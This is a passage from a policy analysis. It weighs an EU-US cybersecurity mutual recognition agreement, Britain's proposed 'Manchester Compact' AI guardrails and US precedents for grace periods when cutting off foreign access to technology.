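Under the trade framework, the EU and the United States committed to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. In such agreements, each side accepts the other's tests or certificates, so a manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. An EU-US agreement might let a lab that had passed an American security assessment sell to European public bodies with fewer extra checks.

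Unlike a working group, a finished agreement could be legally binding, but it would bind Washington only to accept certificates. It would not stop the Commerce Department from demanding an export licence, or affect a warrant or a Section 702 directive. A certificate shows that a lab protects its records well against theft, but the lab's own government could still require it to open them.

The agreement could even weaken Europe's position a little. If European buyers had to accept American certificates, they would find it harder to insist on their own inspections, and American negotiators might cite the agreement against the proposed European limits on foreign-controlled clouds. Much would depend on the text, and the two sides have so far promised only to work towards one.

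### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has the most ambitious proposal, but on a different subject. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

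Quick reporting and independent checks would reduce conduct risk. A compact that labs and governments took seriously would make it harder for a lab to justify staying silent, as Google did about the Gemini break-ins.

None of the guardrails covers cut-offs or access to clients' code, so the compact as announced would not bind Washington on either. The last guardrail might even support a cut-off, since keeping AI from bad actors is close to Lutnick's reason for the June order.

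Guaranteed access would be difficult to negotiate in the G20 because China and Russia are members, and Washington is not going to promise them Mythos. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. That makes sense for preventing a loss of control over AI, but a smaller group of allies would have better prospects of agreeing on access to restricted cyber models.

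The G20 has also just moved towards lighter regulation. On 2 September all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American proposal that asks governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulators for it, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The principles, which Lutnick announced, are not binding. Burnham's government has to persuade the same members to accept stricter expectations a year later. Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so a weak compact would leave it with little international agreement or domestic AI law for some time.

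Burnham's one offer that doesn't depend on the G20 was to share the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute with other countries. The institute already coordinates an international network on measuring AI models, which includes the EU's AI Office. Its expertise could help a government without its own testers evaluate models, but not protect its code.

### What Washington has accepted before

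A promise about cutting off access could be useful without being absolute. The grid operator could manage with a few months' notice. The United States has given that much to other companies' customers, though foreign users of Fable 5 got only one evening. In May 2019, days after restricting American sales to Huawei, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let existing phone networks keep running for 90 days. The licence also allowed people to report security flaws to Huawei. Kaspersky's American customers kept getting updates for about three months after the 2024 ban.

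Commerce could add a similar grace period for allied infrastructure to its own regulations without a treaty. It would probably want an exception for emergencies, and officials described the June jailbreak as an emergency. It could also repeal the rule later. Even so, a rule would be a firmer commitment than anything in the Commission's plan or the Manchester Compact, because Commerce could not ignore it without first changing it openly.

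The United States has signed CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia on criminal evidence, but it has been less willing to limit its intelligence agencies. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, Germany asked for a mutual no-spying agreement, and the talks failed within months. A promise not to spy on allies' lists of findings would meet the same resistance.

The United States might more easily promise to warn an ally about any serious flaw it finds in that ally's power grid or water supply. Its rules on undisclosed flaws already let it warn allied governments in secret, so the promise would only require it to do what it is already allowed to do. The operator of the grid or water supply could not check whether the United States had kept the promise.
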